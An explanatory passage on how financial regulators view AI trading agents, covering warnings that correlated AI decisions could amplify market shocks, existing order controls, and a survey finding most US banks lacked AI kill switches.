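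The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown. They also report that Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about AI trading agents in June. One concern was that the agents might make "correlated trading decisions".

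The existing rules apply whether a person or an AI agent made the decision. The price bands apply to every order, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked either a switch to turn off their AI models or a procedure for reporting failures.
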